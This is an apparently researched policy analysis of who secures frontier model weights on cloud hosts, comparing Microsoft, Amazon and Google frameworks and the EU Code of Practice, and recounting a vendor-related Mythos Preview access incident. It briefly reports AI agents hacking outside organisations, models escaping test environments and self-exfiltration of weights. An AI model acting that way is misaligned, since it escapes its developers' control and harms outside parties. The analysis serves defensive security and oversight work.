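- Microsoft runs a first round of tests on "any model" that falls under the frontier AI laws of the EU, California or New York, and every model it tests this way gets baseline security. Taken literally, this would include Claude and GPT-6 Astra. But the passage begins by limiting the tests to Microsoft's most advanced models, so the narrower reading is more likely.
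- Microsoft also tests another developer's model if it substantially fine-tunes it, meaning that it uses more than a third as much computing power as the original model took. A heavily reworked OpenAI model could qualify, but not one that Microsoft only hosts.

The most dangerous model in Microsoft's data centres may therefore be one that its framework doesn't cover. Microsoft's framework rates a model critical for hacking if, for example, it lets skilled, well-resourced attackers use new and effective methods against hardened targets. Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical for hacking, would probably qualify. The framework would require Microsoft's strictest security if Microsoft had built Astra, but as a host, Microsoft only has to provide the security required by its service terms and its contract with OpenAI.

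Microsoft already has a licence to OpenAI's models, so its executives would have less to gain from stealing Astra's weights than Claude's. An outsider who broke into Microsoft's data centres could want to steal either model's weights.

### Amazon's framework and its company-wide security

Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework in February 2025 and promised to revisit it at least once a year, but does not appear to have replaced it. The framework covers "frontier models developed by Amazon". Amazon's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a report to the OECD on how the company manages AI risks, also focuses on Amazon's own models, the Nova family.

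Amazon's framework sets one threshold each for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Amazon promises that if one of its models crosses a threshold, it will protect the weights against unauthorised access and will not deploy the model until its safeguards are adequate. It does not name the attackers it intends to stop. The framework states no level of security for a partner running an Amazon model to match, and it does not require partners to meet one.

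An appendix describes the security that Amazon already applies across the company. Much of it protects the buildings and machines, so it should help every customer who keeps model weights there.

- Amazon runs background checks on its employees where the law allows and monitors their access to sensitive material for unusual patterns.
- The people who build and run its data centres have no access to the software on the servers.
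- Staff who don't work in a data centre every day must give a reason to enter one, and they get temporary access for a specific task. Amazon films the sites and keeps access records for at least ten years.
- A dedicated team vets and tracks the companies that supply hardware components.
- All servers that train or run AI models on AWS use Nitro.

These measures address the risk of a dishonest technician more fully than anything in Google's or Microsoft's framework. Amazon separates physical work from software access, so a technician who can open a server should not also be able to log in to it, though attacks on the hardware itself don't require a login. But Amazon presents the appendix as a summary of current practice, and does not promise there to maintain these controls for Anthropic's weights or to tell Anthropic if it changes them.

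### What Amazon offers for weights on Bedrock

Outside the framework, AWS has given more detail on how it protects hosted models. In December 2025 it introduced Mantle, a system for running models on Bedrock. According to AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, no Amazon operator can sign in to the machines, because AWS left out the tools that administrators normally use to do so. Every software update needs a valid signature to run. The parts of Mantle that handle model weights also produce signed attestations.

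At least one of Anthropic's most sensitive models, Claude Mythos Preview, has run on this system. LiteLLM's *Amazon Bedrock Mantle*, the documentation for a tool that connects software to AI models, lists it among the models that customers can reach through Mantle. So Amazon appears to use attestation for some of Claude's weights, which its general descriptions of Nitro left unclear.

In *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, a 2026 post about the return of Claude Fable 5 to Bedrock, AWS security chief Amy Herzog credited Mantle with "industry-leading privacy and protection for model weights". She did not explain how AWS had compared itself with other hosts or which attackers it could stop.

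In the Mantle post's more detailed promise, AWS says that nobody from AWS, the customer or the model's developer can access customer data, meaning the prompts users send and the answers they receive. It makes no such promise about the weights. An operator who can't sign in to a machine can't copy the weights from it that way either. But the weights also have to be stored somewhere and delivered to Mantle, and AWS does not describe who can access them before they arrive.

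Mantle would also give less protection against an executive than against an operator. Amazon presumably controls which software gets a valid signature, so someone with enough authority could get approval for a program that exports the weights. Anthropic could prevent this if it controlled the decryption key, but AWS doesn't say whether Anthropic does.

Contract terms could add some protection. In a presentation, AWS (2026) describes the limits its service terms place on its operators as legally binding. But Amazon itself holds the account for the Bedrock copy of Claude, so Anthropic would probably have to rely on its own agreement with Amazon.

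### Why the hosts' frameworks stop at their own models

The scope is narrow partly because Microsoft and Amazon both trace their frameworks to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AI companies made in May 2024 in their role as developers. It also makes practical sense for the developer to choose the level of security and put it in the contract, because the developer tests the model and knows how dangerous it is, while a host may know only what the developer tells it.

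But the host controls the building, the staff and the network, and a developer's framework can't bind the host. A host could resolve this by promising to accept the customer's rating of how dangerous a model is, and to protect its weights as well as it would protect an equally dangerous model of its own. Google, Microsoft and Amazon make no such promise in their frameworks.

Anthropic's and Amazon's safety frameworks can both leave out the Bedrock copy of Claude. Anthropic removed its clause on partners' environments in February 2026, and Amazon's framework covers only Amazon's models. The contract between the two companies may well cover this copy, but its security terms do not appear to be public.

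### Meta and xAI

The current version of Meta's framework is its second, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which Meta announced on 8 April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. It covers how Meta develops its own models. Meta defines its thresholds by how much a model would contribute to specific scenarios that could end in catastrophe. If a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta can't reduce the risk, Meta promises to carry out a set list of measures.

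The latest version of xAI's framework appears to be the one dated 30 June 2026. In it, xAI (2026) organises its safety work around the behaviour of individual models: how easily people can abuse them, whether they have worrying tendencies such as deceiving users, and whether they have abilities, such as hacking, that can be used for good or harm. In the previous version, xAI (2025) described the framework's subject as the risks of "xAI's AI models" and said the framework complied with California's SB 53. That description does not cover a tenant's model, and SB 53 would not require it to, because the law requires developers to describe how they secure their own models.

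Tenants matter for xAI because it may be a host as well as a developer. Sacra, a firm that profiles private companies, reports that xAI leases computing power to others and is building and operating data centres in Saudi Arabia with HUMAIN, a Saudi company that is helping to spread the use of Grok models there. If Grok runs at those sites, xAI would have to consider HUMAIN's staff as well as its own. Sacra's profile doesn't establish which models are at which sites, or whether any tenant keeps frontier weights on xAI's machines.

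### When a developer publishes the weights

If anyone can download a model's weights, it doesn't matter whether partners protect them as well as the developer does. A thief has no reason to steal a file that is free online, and a contract requiring a partner to guard it would achieve nothing. The developer has already accepted the risks that security was meant to prevent, including that people will remove the model's safeguards and run it without supervision.

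This now applies to some models from large American developers. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. On 1 December, Amazon (2026) released its Ergo model with open weights, and its comparison of open models included one called Muse Spark Open.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer needs to keep that version secret. But Meta and Amazon still have to protect the weights before release, along with any stronger models they keep private. Hosts still have to guard against tampering, since someone could alter a published model on a host's servers without its users noticing. A developer with access to the host's copy can detect this by comparing it with the published one.

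Publishing one model can also weaken the protection of others. Google may lower the security it recommends for a model if its abilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. Anyone can copy a published model, so if Meta or Amazon published one as capable as a Google model, Google could recommend weaker security for its own. Microsoft also considers open models when judging how much danger its own models add. Such comparisons are reasonable if the models really are equivalent, but a developer that wants to save money has an incentive to find that they are.

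### The five questions applied to the hosts

Google, Microsoft and Amazon all consider their own staff a potential threat, but their frameworks give them little reason to consider an executive who orders a theft, because an executive doesn't normally need to steal a model that the company already owns. The danger arises when the company holds a competitor's model, and all three frameworks exclude such models, except those that Microsoft substantially fine-tunes. The table covers these three companies because they host Claude. It separates each framework's stated aims and conditions from measures that the company offers only as examples.

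| Question | Google | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope: its own models on others' machines | Unclear: security applies to "the model weights", but the controls are Google's own | No rule: "Microsoft operates the infrastructure" | No rule: the controls are those of Amazon and AWS |
| Scope: others' models on its machines | No: a frontier model is one that rivals "other Google models" | No, unless it substantially fine-tunes them: "first party frontier model development" | No: "frontier models developed by Amazon" |
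| Standard: what it promises | Recommended levels, or security that Google judges "adequate" | For high-risk models, protection against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats" | No deployment past a threshold without "appropriate safeguards" |
| Standard: what it gives as examples | Insider-risk teams and background checks, which Level 2+ "may include" | Restricted access, encryption and simulated thefts, as "examples of requirements" | Nitro, encryption and login tokens, as parts of "our existing security approach" |
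| Proof | Penetration tests of "security infrastructure at Google" | Simulated thefts, by third parties "where appropriate" | "Third party security design reviews" of Nitro; attestation in Mantle, outside the framework |
| Threat: the technician | Covered for Google's models if "insider threats" include data-centre staff | Covered for high-risk Microsoft models on the same condition | Addressed by company-wide controls, which Amazon describes but does not promise to customers |
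| Threat: the executive | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Disclosure | Google will "aim to" inform governments if a model poses a serious risk it has not mitigated | Reports serious incidents to regulators and "impacted customers as appropriate" | Publishes safety and security evaluations at launch, with no duty to announce a security shortfall |

Microsoft's promise to report incidents to affected customers comes closest to a duty that Anthropic or OpenAI could rely on. It applies to serious incidents that may endanger public safety or national security, as a theft of Astra's weights surely would. But the promise is in a framework for Microsoft's own models, and the words "as appropriate" let Microsoft decide whom to tell. It also covers only incidents, so if a host's security fell below the level agreed with a developer, the host could say nothing until someone exploited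 the weakness.

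## What the EU Code of Practice requires for weights held by others

Developers cannot rewrite the EU's AI Act the way they can rewrite their own safety frameworks, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Article 55 of the Act applies to companies that put general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, on the EU market. They must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. When a developer rents computing power, that infrastructure is someone else's data centre, so the duty plausibly covers the building where a cloud host keeps the weights. The duty falls on the developer, however, and Article 55 does not define "adequate".

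The Code of Practice offers developers a detailed way to comply with the AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* covers Article 55. Independent experts drafted the chapter over nine months, and the European Commission published the final version in July 2025. The experts wrote it assuming that only about 5 to 15 developers would have to meet the duties on systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and the experts warned that hundreds of models could pass that threshold within a few years.

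Signing the Code is optional. Developers may show that they comply with the Act by other appropriate methods, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. A signatory that departs from the Code has therefore not automatically broken the law, but it would have to persuade the Commission that it met Article 55 another way.

The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign the Code. Claude's three main cloud hosts have therefore made the same security commitments as Anthropic, but each for its own models. When Amazon hosts Claude, the Code makes Anthropic responsible for protecting Claude's weights.

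### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A Commission spokesman said in September that it can also withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would presumably make hosts stop offering the model in the EU, but it would not by itself remove the weights from their machines.

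The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests were meant to make sure developers had good cybersecurity and physical protection for their models and, above all, to learn how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model. A developer that serves its model from rented data centres can hardly answer the question about physical protection without describing its hosts. Developers have to answer, and the Commission can fine those that ignore a repeated request.

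In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) noted that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more detail, including how they had changed their security practices. The inquiries began with models getting out of test environments, which is a different problem from theft from a host, but they could give the AI Office its first detailed picture of how developers secure the machines their models run on.

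Constantin reported that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents, because they think its research exemption covers testing. If they are right, the Act might also not apply to a model still being trained on a rented cloud. Signatories to the Code still promise to protect a model throughout its life, including during development.

The AI Office also has few people to check what developers tell it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began. A year earlier, the Code's drafters had urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff.

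### Which models and copies Commitment 6 covers

In Commitment 6, signatories commit to adequate protection "for their models and their physical infrastructure", to keep the risks from unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and theft acceptable. The second "their" is ambiguous. If it refers to the signatories, a data centre owned by Amazon might fall outside the commitment. If it refers to the models, the data centre is covered, whoever owns it. Reading "their" as the models' fits Article 55 better. It also fits the Code's rule that signatories read every commitment in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

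The duty to protect a model's weights lasts until the signatory publishes them for download or securely deletes them. It therefore still applies after the model is withdrawn from sale if a cloud provider continues to store the weights. If the copy is in accounts the signatory cannot access, the signatory needs the host to delete it and needs a way to confirm the deletion.

Under the Code, copies tuned for different purposes or with different safeguards count as versions of the same model. A developer that adapts its model for one partner therefore generally has to protect the adapted weights as well.

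Some copies of weights on hosts' machines do not have to meet the Act's requirements yet. The Future of Life Institute notes that developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. This deadline applies to Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025.

Signatories also don't have to apply Commitment 6 to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. As open models improve, more closed models will lose the commitment's protection, including copies that partners still run for customers. For example, every closed model weaker than Ergo qualified for the exemption once Amazon published Ergo's weights.

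The Code does not explain how to compare two models with different strengths. A closed model might be worse than Ergo at programming and better at biology. A cautious signatory would keep protecting the closed model because a thief might want its biology capabilities, but a signatory that compared average scores could decide that protection was no longer necessary.

### Choosing the attackers to stop

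Under Measure 6.1, each signatory defines a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers its security is meant to stop. The goal must include "non-state external threats", "insider threats" and any other attackers the signatory expects, and it must take into account the models' current and expected capabilities. Under the Code's glossary, "including" introduces a minimum, so a signatory cannot drop any attackers from this list.

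The third draft of the Code, from March 2025, would have required all signatories to meet at least RAND's SL3 security level or an equivalent. The final text mentions RAND's report only as an example of guidance with which signatories can compare their measures. The chairs who led the drafting acknowledged difficult trade-offs and legal constraints in their closing statement, but they did not connect these to weight security.

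Dropping the draft's SL3 wording may change what is required of partners more than which attackers developers must defend against. The glossary defines non-state external threats as operations roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. That is close to the criminal syndicates and industrial spies that a system at SL3 should stop. But SL3 also includes RAND's rule that suppliers need "commensurate" security. Under the draft's wording, the AI Office could have asked each signatory how its hosts compared with that rule. The final Code contains no equivalent rule about suppliers.

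Appendix 4 sets out objectives and at least one method of achieving each. Measure 6.2 lets a signatory depart from a listed method in meeting its goal, for instance because of its "digital infrastructure", but the signatory must then use another method that achieves the same objective. A developer that rents its servers can therefore rely on the host's guards instead of its own, but it must still ensure that the objectives for physical security are met.

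Signatories may introduce the measures in stages as a model becomes more capable. Several of the methods apply only "as appropriate", which the glossary defines narrowly as suitable and necessary to reduce systemic risk, through best practice or something better. A host's "industry-standard" security would not automatically meet that definition, because best practice under the Code means what developers of the most capable models accept, and most cloud customers have nothing comparable to protect.

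### One closed model on two clouds

Appendix 4.2 sets six objectives for protecting "unreleased model parameters". Suppose a signatory serves one closed model from two clouds. On the rental cloud, it rents servers and runs the model itself. On the catalogue cloud, the host runs the model in its own accounts, as Amazon does with Claude on Bedrock.

1. **Registry.** The signatory must account for all stored copies "across all devices and locations", using a secure internal registry. It can keep the registry itself, and on the rental cloud it can list the regions and storage accounts it uses. Only the host knows which physical disks hold the data and where the backups are. On the catalogue cloud, the signatory depends on the host for nearly every entry after the first delivery.

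2. **Copying.** The signatory must prevent unauthorised copying to "unmanaged devices", with access controls and alerts on every device that stores the weights. It can set up both in its own rental accounts, but the host has to do so in the catalogue accounts and on the machines underneath both services. The objective also has a weakness when the host is the thief. If an executive orders a copy made to another of the company's own servers, the host does manage that device, so an alert designed for unmanaged devices might never go off.

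3. **Encryption in transit and storage.** The signatory can encrypt the weights before they leave its own systems, without any help. The method calls for keys kept securely on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip inside a computer, and in a cloud that chip is in the host's hardware. The Code does not specify who should control the key, although a host that controls it can decrypt the file.

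4. **Temporary storage.** The weights may be decrypted only for legitimate use and only into memory that does not keep its contents when the power goes off. On the rental cloud, the signatory's software does the decrypting, so the signatory can mostly meet this objective alone. It still needs the host not to save a snapshot of the running machine to disk. On the catalogue cloud, the host has to do all of this.

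5. **Use.** To prevent unauthorised access while the model is running, the signatory should use confidential computing "as appropriate", with attestation. It can check the evidence itself, but the host must provide suitable chips and, on the catalogue cloud, build its service around them. Even then, people who can open the server may be able to defeat the protection.

6. **Physical access.** Only people whose work requires it may enter the data centre, and someone must regularly inspect the site for unauthorised people or devices. In both clouds, only the host can carry this out. The signatory could ask to send its own inspectors, but it has no right to enter unless the host agrees to one.

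The signatory must achieve the same objectives on both clouds, although it can do a fair amount alone on the rental cloud and very little on the catalogue cloud. In effect, it must obtain something from the hosts, and the Code lets it decide what. Neither Commitment 6 nor Appendix 4 mentions contracts with hosts, audits of them or a right to inspect their buildings.

The Code comes closest to calling for a contract in one of its recitals, which set out principles and contain no specific commitments. In that recital, signatories recognise the importance of cooperating with licensees and companies that build on their models, possibly through agreements to share information about systemic risk. A serving partner could be a licensee, but an agreement to share information does not oblige the partner to protect the weights to any particular standard.

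This approach accommodates different hosting arrangements better than a fixed list of contract terms would. A developer with good attestation and sole control of the key may need fewer promises from its host than one that hands over a readable copy, and the Code allows for both. But a developer can also claim to meet an objective by assuming that its host performs well. Whether the AI Office accepts that assumption depends on how closely it questions the developer.

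### The security measures outside Appendix 4.2

The other parts of Appendix 4 fit a developer's own offices and staff better than a host's data centre. Appendix 4.1 calls for ordinary precautions such as multi-factor authentication, email filtering, prompt software updates and separate guest networks. A host needs most of these too, but the developer can't check that every machine in the host's building has the latest patch.

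Appendix 4.3 covers the software and people that can reach the weights while the model is in use. The signatory must explicitly authorise each of them, review the list at least every six months and limit how many people have access through interfaces without extra protection. On the catalogue cloud, some of these people work for the host. The signatory would need the host to identify them, or at least to confirm how many there are and who approved them.

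To guard against insider threats, Appendix 4.4 calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to the weights or to systems that control access to them. The stated objective is to protect the weights from people "attempting to gain work-related access with the Signatory", which describes someone applying for a job at the developer. A spy who gets a job at the host could be just as dangerous, but no listed measure covers the host's recruitment.

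Appendix 4.5 covers proof that the security works, including simulated attacks on network and physical access controls, tests of staff integrity, and software that detects intruders "on all networks and devices". Taken literally, this would include a host's servers, but a signatory can't install monitoring software in the layer beneath the machines it rents. The host would have to do the monitoring and pass on the alerts, or the signatory would have to justify an alternative.

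Signatories also need regular independent security reviews if their own expertise is inadequate. A developer with a strong security team can therefore argue that it doesn't need these reviews, even if its team has never been inside the host's data centre. The glossary defines an independent reviewer as one that does not depend on the signatory, but it does not require independence from the host. NCC Group's review of Nitro could therefore count as independent if Anthropic relied on it, even though Amazon commissioned it.

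### What "unreleased" means

Appendices 4.2 and 4.3 apply to "unreleased" parameters, but the glossary does not define the word. As in SB 53, it could mean parameters that the developer has not published, or only those of a model that has not yet launched. Under the second meaning, the six objectives would stop applying on the day customers got access.

The first meaning is much more plausible. Signatories must maintain their security measures until they publish or delete the parameters, and elsewhere the Code uses "placing on the market" to refer to a launch. Appendix 4.3 lists limiting the rate of output from interfaces as one method, which is particularly useful for a model that serves many customers. The second meaning would also remove the most detailed protections just as the developer sends copies to its serving partners.

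The second meaning is still possible, because the Code's measure on safeguards against misuse refers to a model's "release and distribution strategy", and a release in that sense can include access through a paid service. A signatory that adopted this meaning would still have to meet its Security Goal, because neither Commitment 6 nor Measure 6.1 contains the word "unreleased". But it could claim that it no longer had to keep a registry or justify its departures from the six listed methods.

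### The technician and the executive under the Code

The Code defines insider threats more broadly than any of the developers' frameworks do, as hostile operations by people or AI systems "with access to sensitive organisational resources". Its examples include senior management, senior researchers, disgruntled employees and industrial spies who have infiltrated their target. The definition does not specify whose organisation it means, which leaves open the question that divided Habryka and Karnofsky.

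"Insider" could mean anyone with access to the weights, whoever employs them, because the weights are among the developer's most sensitive resources. It could also mean only people within the developer's own organisation, as most of the examples seem to assume.

| Attacker | If access to the weights is enough | If insiders must belong to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| A host's technician acting alone | Insider | Not an insider, and hardly comparable to ten professionals; covered only if the developer expects such an attack |
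| A criminal gang that bribes the technician | Covered as an external threat, and the technician is also an insider | Covered as an external threat |
| A host's executive who orders a theft | Insider, because senior management is one of the examples | Doubtful: the host has far more resources than the definition of an external threat assumes, and may already have access |

The Code's definition of external threats covers the gang on either reading. It describes attackers with "no pre-existing access to the target organisation", and a gang that starts without access and then bribes a technician to get it still meets that condition. A budget of €1 million would pay for a large bribe. Anthropic's 2025 policy left open whether such a gang was covered.

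The executive is harder to classify. A host that already stores the weights arguably has pre-existing access, so it would fall outside the definition of an external threat. If the executive isn't an insider either, only the clause on "other expected threat actors" could apply, and a developer could answer that it doesn't expect its host to steal the weights.

On balance, the access reading is better. The definition is based on access, the examples are not exhaustive, and an insider can be loyal to someone outside the company, as a spy who has infiltrated it would be. This reading also serves the Code's purpose, since a stolen model is equally dangerous whoever employed the thief.

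Anthropic may fall short of the Code even for its own staff, because its February 2026 Risk Report excludes insiders with access to systems that process the weights. The Code's definition of insider threats centers on people with that kind of access, and signatories can't leave insider threats out of the Security Goal. Anthropic might set a stricter goal in the documents it gives the AI Office. It could also argue that the Code lets it introduce the strongest measures in stages, or that a goal states what its security is intended to stop and doesn't guarantee success. Every signatory may need that last argument if no frontier developer can currently stop such insiders, as Anthropic reportedly acknowledged in August.

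### What the AI Office learns and what the public learns

Before a signatory launches a model, it has to prepare a Model Report for the AI Office. The report states the Security Goal, describes all the security measures and explains how they meet the goal. If the signatory has replaced a method listed in Appendix 4, it must justify the alternative. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those that national security laws require.

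This gives the AI Office a good opportunity to ask about hosts. In the two-cloud example, the signatory should explain how it prevents physical access in each cloud, but it might not have to report a departure. If a host restricts entry to its own data centre, the signatory can say that the listed method is in place. If the catalogue cloud doesn't use confidential computing, the signatory can argue that it wasn't "appropriate" there. The AI Office would then have to notice the weakness in the general description.

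The AI Office can also receive the security description after the launch. A signatory that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report explains why the overall risk is acceptable but need not contain the section on security measures. A new model could therefore run on several hosts' machines for about three weeks before the AI Office learns how the developer protects it there.

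Signatories must generally update the reports on their most capable models every six months, and sooner if something materially undermines the case that the risk is acceptable. The Code's examples of such changes don't include giving the weights to a new host, and a developer could reasonably conclude that a host with good security doesn't undermine the case. If a signatory finds out that a host's security has deteriorated, it may have to reassess its whole framework, because the Code lists security measures becoming "materially less effective" as a possible reason for reassessment.

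Theft has a stricter reporting deadline. A signatory must send an initial report within five days of learning, or reasonably suspecting, that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the exfiltration of weights. The glossary defines exfiltration as access to the weights, or their transfer from secure storage, by an unauthorised actor or by the model itself. The definition makes no exception for third-party storage, so it covers theft from a host.

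This is much broader than the reporting rule in SB 53, because it applies even if the theft hurt no one. The signatory must also send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Under the Code's definition, the signatory resolves an incident by taking corrective measures that repair the harm where possible and deal with the remaining risk, so it can resolve a theft even though it cannot get the weights back.

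The five-day deadline runs from when the signatory becomes aware of the incident, and a host may know weeks earlier. Signatories promise to tell third parties about channels for reporting serious incidents, but this does not require a host to report anything. Mätzler notes that the AI Office now has a channel for companies that build on others' models and a tool for whistleblowers. A host's employee who saw a theft covered up could perhaps use the whistleblower tool. A developer that wants to be sure of hearing promptly needs a notification deadline in its contract with the host.

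The public sees much less, because Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may also remove anything that would weaken security or reveal sensitive commercial information. Their arrangements with a host could easily fall under both exceptions.

### The five questions applied to the Code

1. Scope: yes, on the most natural reading. Signatories must account for copies on "all devices and locations" and protect them until they publish or delete the weights. A signatory could challenge this by arguing that a launched model is no longer "unreleased", or that a host's data centre isn't part of its own physical infrastructure.

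2. Standard: equivalent in outcome, though no clause requires it of the partner. The signatory sets one Security Goal for the model and has to meet the objectives wherever the weights are. Since signatories choose their own goals above the minimum, two developers using the same host could require different levels of protection from it.

3. Proof: weak where hosts are concerned. The signatory must explain its measures to the AI Office, but it need not obtain a flow-down or audit the host, and it needs attestation only where confidential computing is appropriate. An open letter from three civil-society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers made a broader complaint in November, Uuk reports: the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. The signers want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims.

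4. Threat: probably covered, for both people. The technician and the executive are insiders if access to the weights is what counts. If insiders have to belong to the developer, a technician working for a gang is still covered, but a technician acting alone and the executive may not be.

5. Disclosure: good to the AI Office and poor to the public. The AI Office should learn of a theft within five days of the developer's becoming aware of it, and it can demand information about a host's security at any time. A shortfall that causes no incident might appear in the next Model Report if the developer knows about it, but no rule requires anyone to announce it publicly.

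## Contractors, vendors and outside evaluators

Cloud hosts and serving partners need a copy of the weights, but most other companies a developer relies on do not. These companies grade a model's answers during training, test it before release, or maintain the software and servers around it. Much of this work only requires sending the model prompts and reading its replies, so the weights can stay on machines run by the developer or its hosts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) assumes this arrangement when it advises outside testers to limit their test environments to one outside connection, to the model's API (the interface through which software sends it requests).

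| Who | What they usually get | What a thief could gain through them |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who write or rate answers for training | Conversations with the model | Use of the model until the developer notices |
| Outside evaluators | Conversations with the model, often with fewer safeguards, and sometimes data about its inner workings | Use of a less restricted model, and possibly some knowledge of how it works |
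| Contractors who run servers or security tools | Logins or administrative rights | Possibly the weights |

When a developer discovers a problem, it can cancel the access of a rater, an evaluator or a server administrator. But by then someone may have used the administrator's login to copy the weights.

### The Code's rules for contractors and evaluators

The European Commission's Code of Practice mentions both contractors and evaluators. The background checks in Appendix 4.4 cover contractors who might reasonably obtain read or write access to unreleased weights or to the systems that manage this access. That would include a contractor who administers the servers where the weights are stored, but not one who only rates the model's answers, because a person can't read or change the weights by talking to the model. The appendix doesn't specify who must carry out the checks, so a developer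 could leave them to the contractor's employer.

Appendix 3.5 covers the independent evaluators that signatories must generally bring in before they launch a model. Evaluators need relevant expertise and "appropriate internal and external information security protocols", and they must agree to protect any confidential commercial information they see. The Code's narrow definition of "appropriate" should make the security requirement demanding. But the appendix lists no protocols and doesn't specify who decides whether an evaluator's protocols are good enough.

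Evaluators may need more access than customers. Under Appendix 3.4, signatories should give them access, as appropriate, to the model's activations (the intermediate values it computes), its gradients (which show how changing each weight would affect the result) and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must consider the security risks of this access and take appropriate precautions.

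The duty to give evaluators access is "without prejudice to" the rule on background checks, so an evaluator's staff would still need checks if they might obtain access to the weights. This cross-reference would serve little purpose if Appendix 4.4, which deals with insider threats, could never apply to people who work for another organisation. That supports counting a host's technician as an "insider", a term whose meaning is disputed, but only modestly, because an evaluator gets its access from the developer, whereas the technician gets it from the host.

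### Why evaluators face a condition that hosts do not

The Code makes information security a condition of working as an evaluator but sets no such condition for a host, which may hold the entire model. One reason is that the Code requires developers to give evaluators access, so a developer needs a legitimate ground for refusing an evaluator with careless security. No rule obliges a developer to use a particular host. The Code also covers hosts' machines indirectly, because developers must meet its objectives for protecting weights wherever they store them.

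Evaluators are also harder to supervise, because signatories may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluator's express permission. This rule protects the integrity of the tests, but a developer that relies on monitoring to catch misuse may have to leave the monitoring to the evaluator while the evaluator is using the least restricted version of the model.

A strict condition can backfire, however. A signatory that searches early and can't find a qualified evaluator may go ahead without outside testing, as long as it accounts for the added uncertainty when it assesses the risk. A developer that set its requirements too high, whether or not in good faith, could therefore exclude small evaluators and avoid scrutiny. Losing outside testing could also weaken security. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*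 credits American and British government evaluators with having "materially improved the security of our systems".

These considerations justify the condition for evaluators, but they don't explain why hosts face no similar one. Evaluators usually put less at risk, since most never hold the weights. A similar condition for hosts would probably exclude few of them, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft could all point to extensive security protocols, so it would add little protection unless the developer also had to obtain evidence that the protocols worked. It would mainly give the AI Office a specific question to ask about each host.

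### What the developers' frameworks say

Anthropic no longer requires itself to review vendors regularly, but it now recommends that the whole industry adopt "centralized controls on third-party applications and software updates" to prevent opportunistic theft of weights. It also says it may redact sensitive details about the organisations it works with from its Risk Reports, so readers may not learn which vendors a problem involved.

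OpenAI vets its suppliers and screens its contractors, but it has publicly promised only recommendations for outside testers. Google DeepMind mentions background checks only as an example of what its security may include.

### Access to Mythos Preview through a vendor

Most of the detailed public information about vendor failures in 2026 comes from Anthropic. Anthropic may simply disclose more than other developers, so this doesn't show that its vendors are worse than theirs. The Next Web's account of Anthropic's August Risk Report noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

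In April 2026 a handful of people in a private online chat group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies to let them strengthen their security before a wider release. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that one member of the group was a contractor for Anthropic. The group also used information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Its members had reportedly used the model since the day Anthropic announced it, though not for cyberattacks.

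eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it was investigating possible unauthorized access to Mythos "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the company had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

This is probably the incident in the August Risk Report in which contractors at data-labelling vendors obtained a key to Anthropic's models. They had access for several weeks and, for about two of them, could use Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the gap the same day. It said nobody had taken weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks. The Next Web doesn't link this account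 to Bloomberg's, but both involve vendors' contractors, Mythos Preview and a discovery in April. If they describe one incident, the public knew the outline in April but learned only in August that the filters had been off.

David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the selected companies probably had access. The number of people with access matters for weights too. Everyone who is meant to use a model needs some kind of access to it, but a host can run the model for thousands of customers while letting only a few of its own staff access the weights.

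### Fifty thousand people vetted by vendors

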